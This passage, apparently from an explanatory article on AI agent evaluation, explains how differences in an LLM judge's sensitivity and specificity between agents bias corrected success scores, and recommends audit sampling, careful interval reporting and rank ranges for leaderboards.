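The older correction is cheaper because a developer can measure the judge once and reuse its error rates for every agent. That works only if the rates are the same for every agent, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Ameur and colleagues calculate the bias when they aren't. Suppose that, on a new agent's runs, the judge's sensitivity is $u$ higher and its specificity $v$ lower than on the labelled runs. If the agent's true success rate is $\theta$, the corrected score is too high by

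$$\frac{u\,\theta + v\,(1-\theta)}{q_1+q_0-1},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the sensitivity and specificity on the labelled runs.

If WebJudge's specificity fell from 0.78 to 0.68 on an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the corrected score would be 18 points too high.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Li had several models judge code patches from 35 agents on SWE-bench Verified and compared their verdicts with the software tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. On the same tasks, judges were more likely to accept failed patches from agents that solved more issues overall, possibly because stronger agents' mistakes look more like correct work. The judges saw only the issue and the patch, so judges that can run the code may vary less from agent to agent.

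This is a serious problem when a developer wants to know whether a new version is better. Li compared 20 pairs of versions and found that the judges' uncorrected estimates of the difference were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. In one comparison, the score changed by −0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two judges.

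Judges may also miss more successes when runs are longer. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps could therefore lose credit for work it completed, although harder tasks may explain part of the drop.

Fiedler gives an example in which the correction increases the error. On multiple-choice biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ correctly put the better model ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

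Estimating separate error rates for different kinds of run could help, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that allows this. But it can require many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated runs into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use, 600 labels covered groups containing only 21% of the runs, and 4,800 labels covered groups containing only 80%.

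The paper recommends auditing a random sample of each agent's runs instead. If people label a random tenth of the runs, each labelled run counts for ten, and the correction is right on average even if the judge's errors follow a pattern nobody has noticed. In the paper's simulations, auditing 12% of runs kept the average error at about 2 points.

To compare two versions of an agent, Li recommends labelling both versions' runs on the same tasks. Adding the judge's verdicts to those labels then helps little. With 80 labelled tasks, the verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5% on the coding data.

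### Reporting the result

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its scores are raw or corrected, how many labels the correction used, and whether those labels came from the agent under test. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. A report that compares agents should show how much the judge's accuracy differs between them and make a weaker claim if the difference is large.

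The intervals also need to account for how the developer collected the data. If tasks come in groups, such as several issues from one software project, treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, this produced at least one false difference between equally good agents 19% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the analysis accounted for the groups. Checking the interval after every new label and stopping when it looks decisive also overstates certainty. Under repeated checking, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at every check only 54% of the time. A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using intervals designed for repeated checks, which are wider.

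For leaderboards, Ameur and colleagues suggest giving each agent a range of possible ranks. If the data show that agent A is better than agent B but can't separate either from agent C, then A's rank is 1–2, B's is 2–3 and C's is 1–3.
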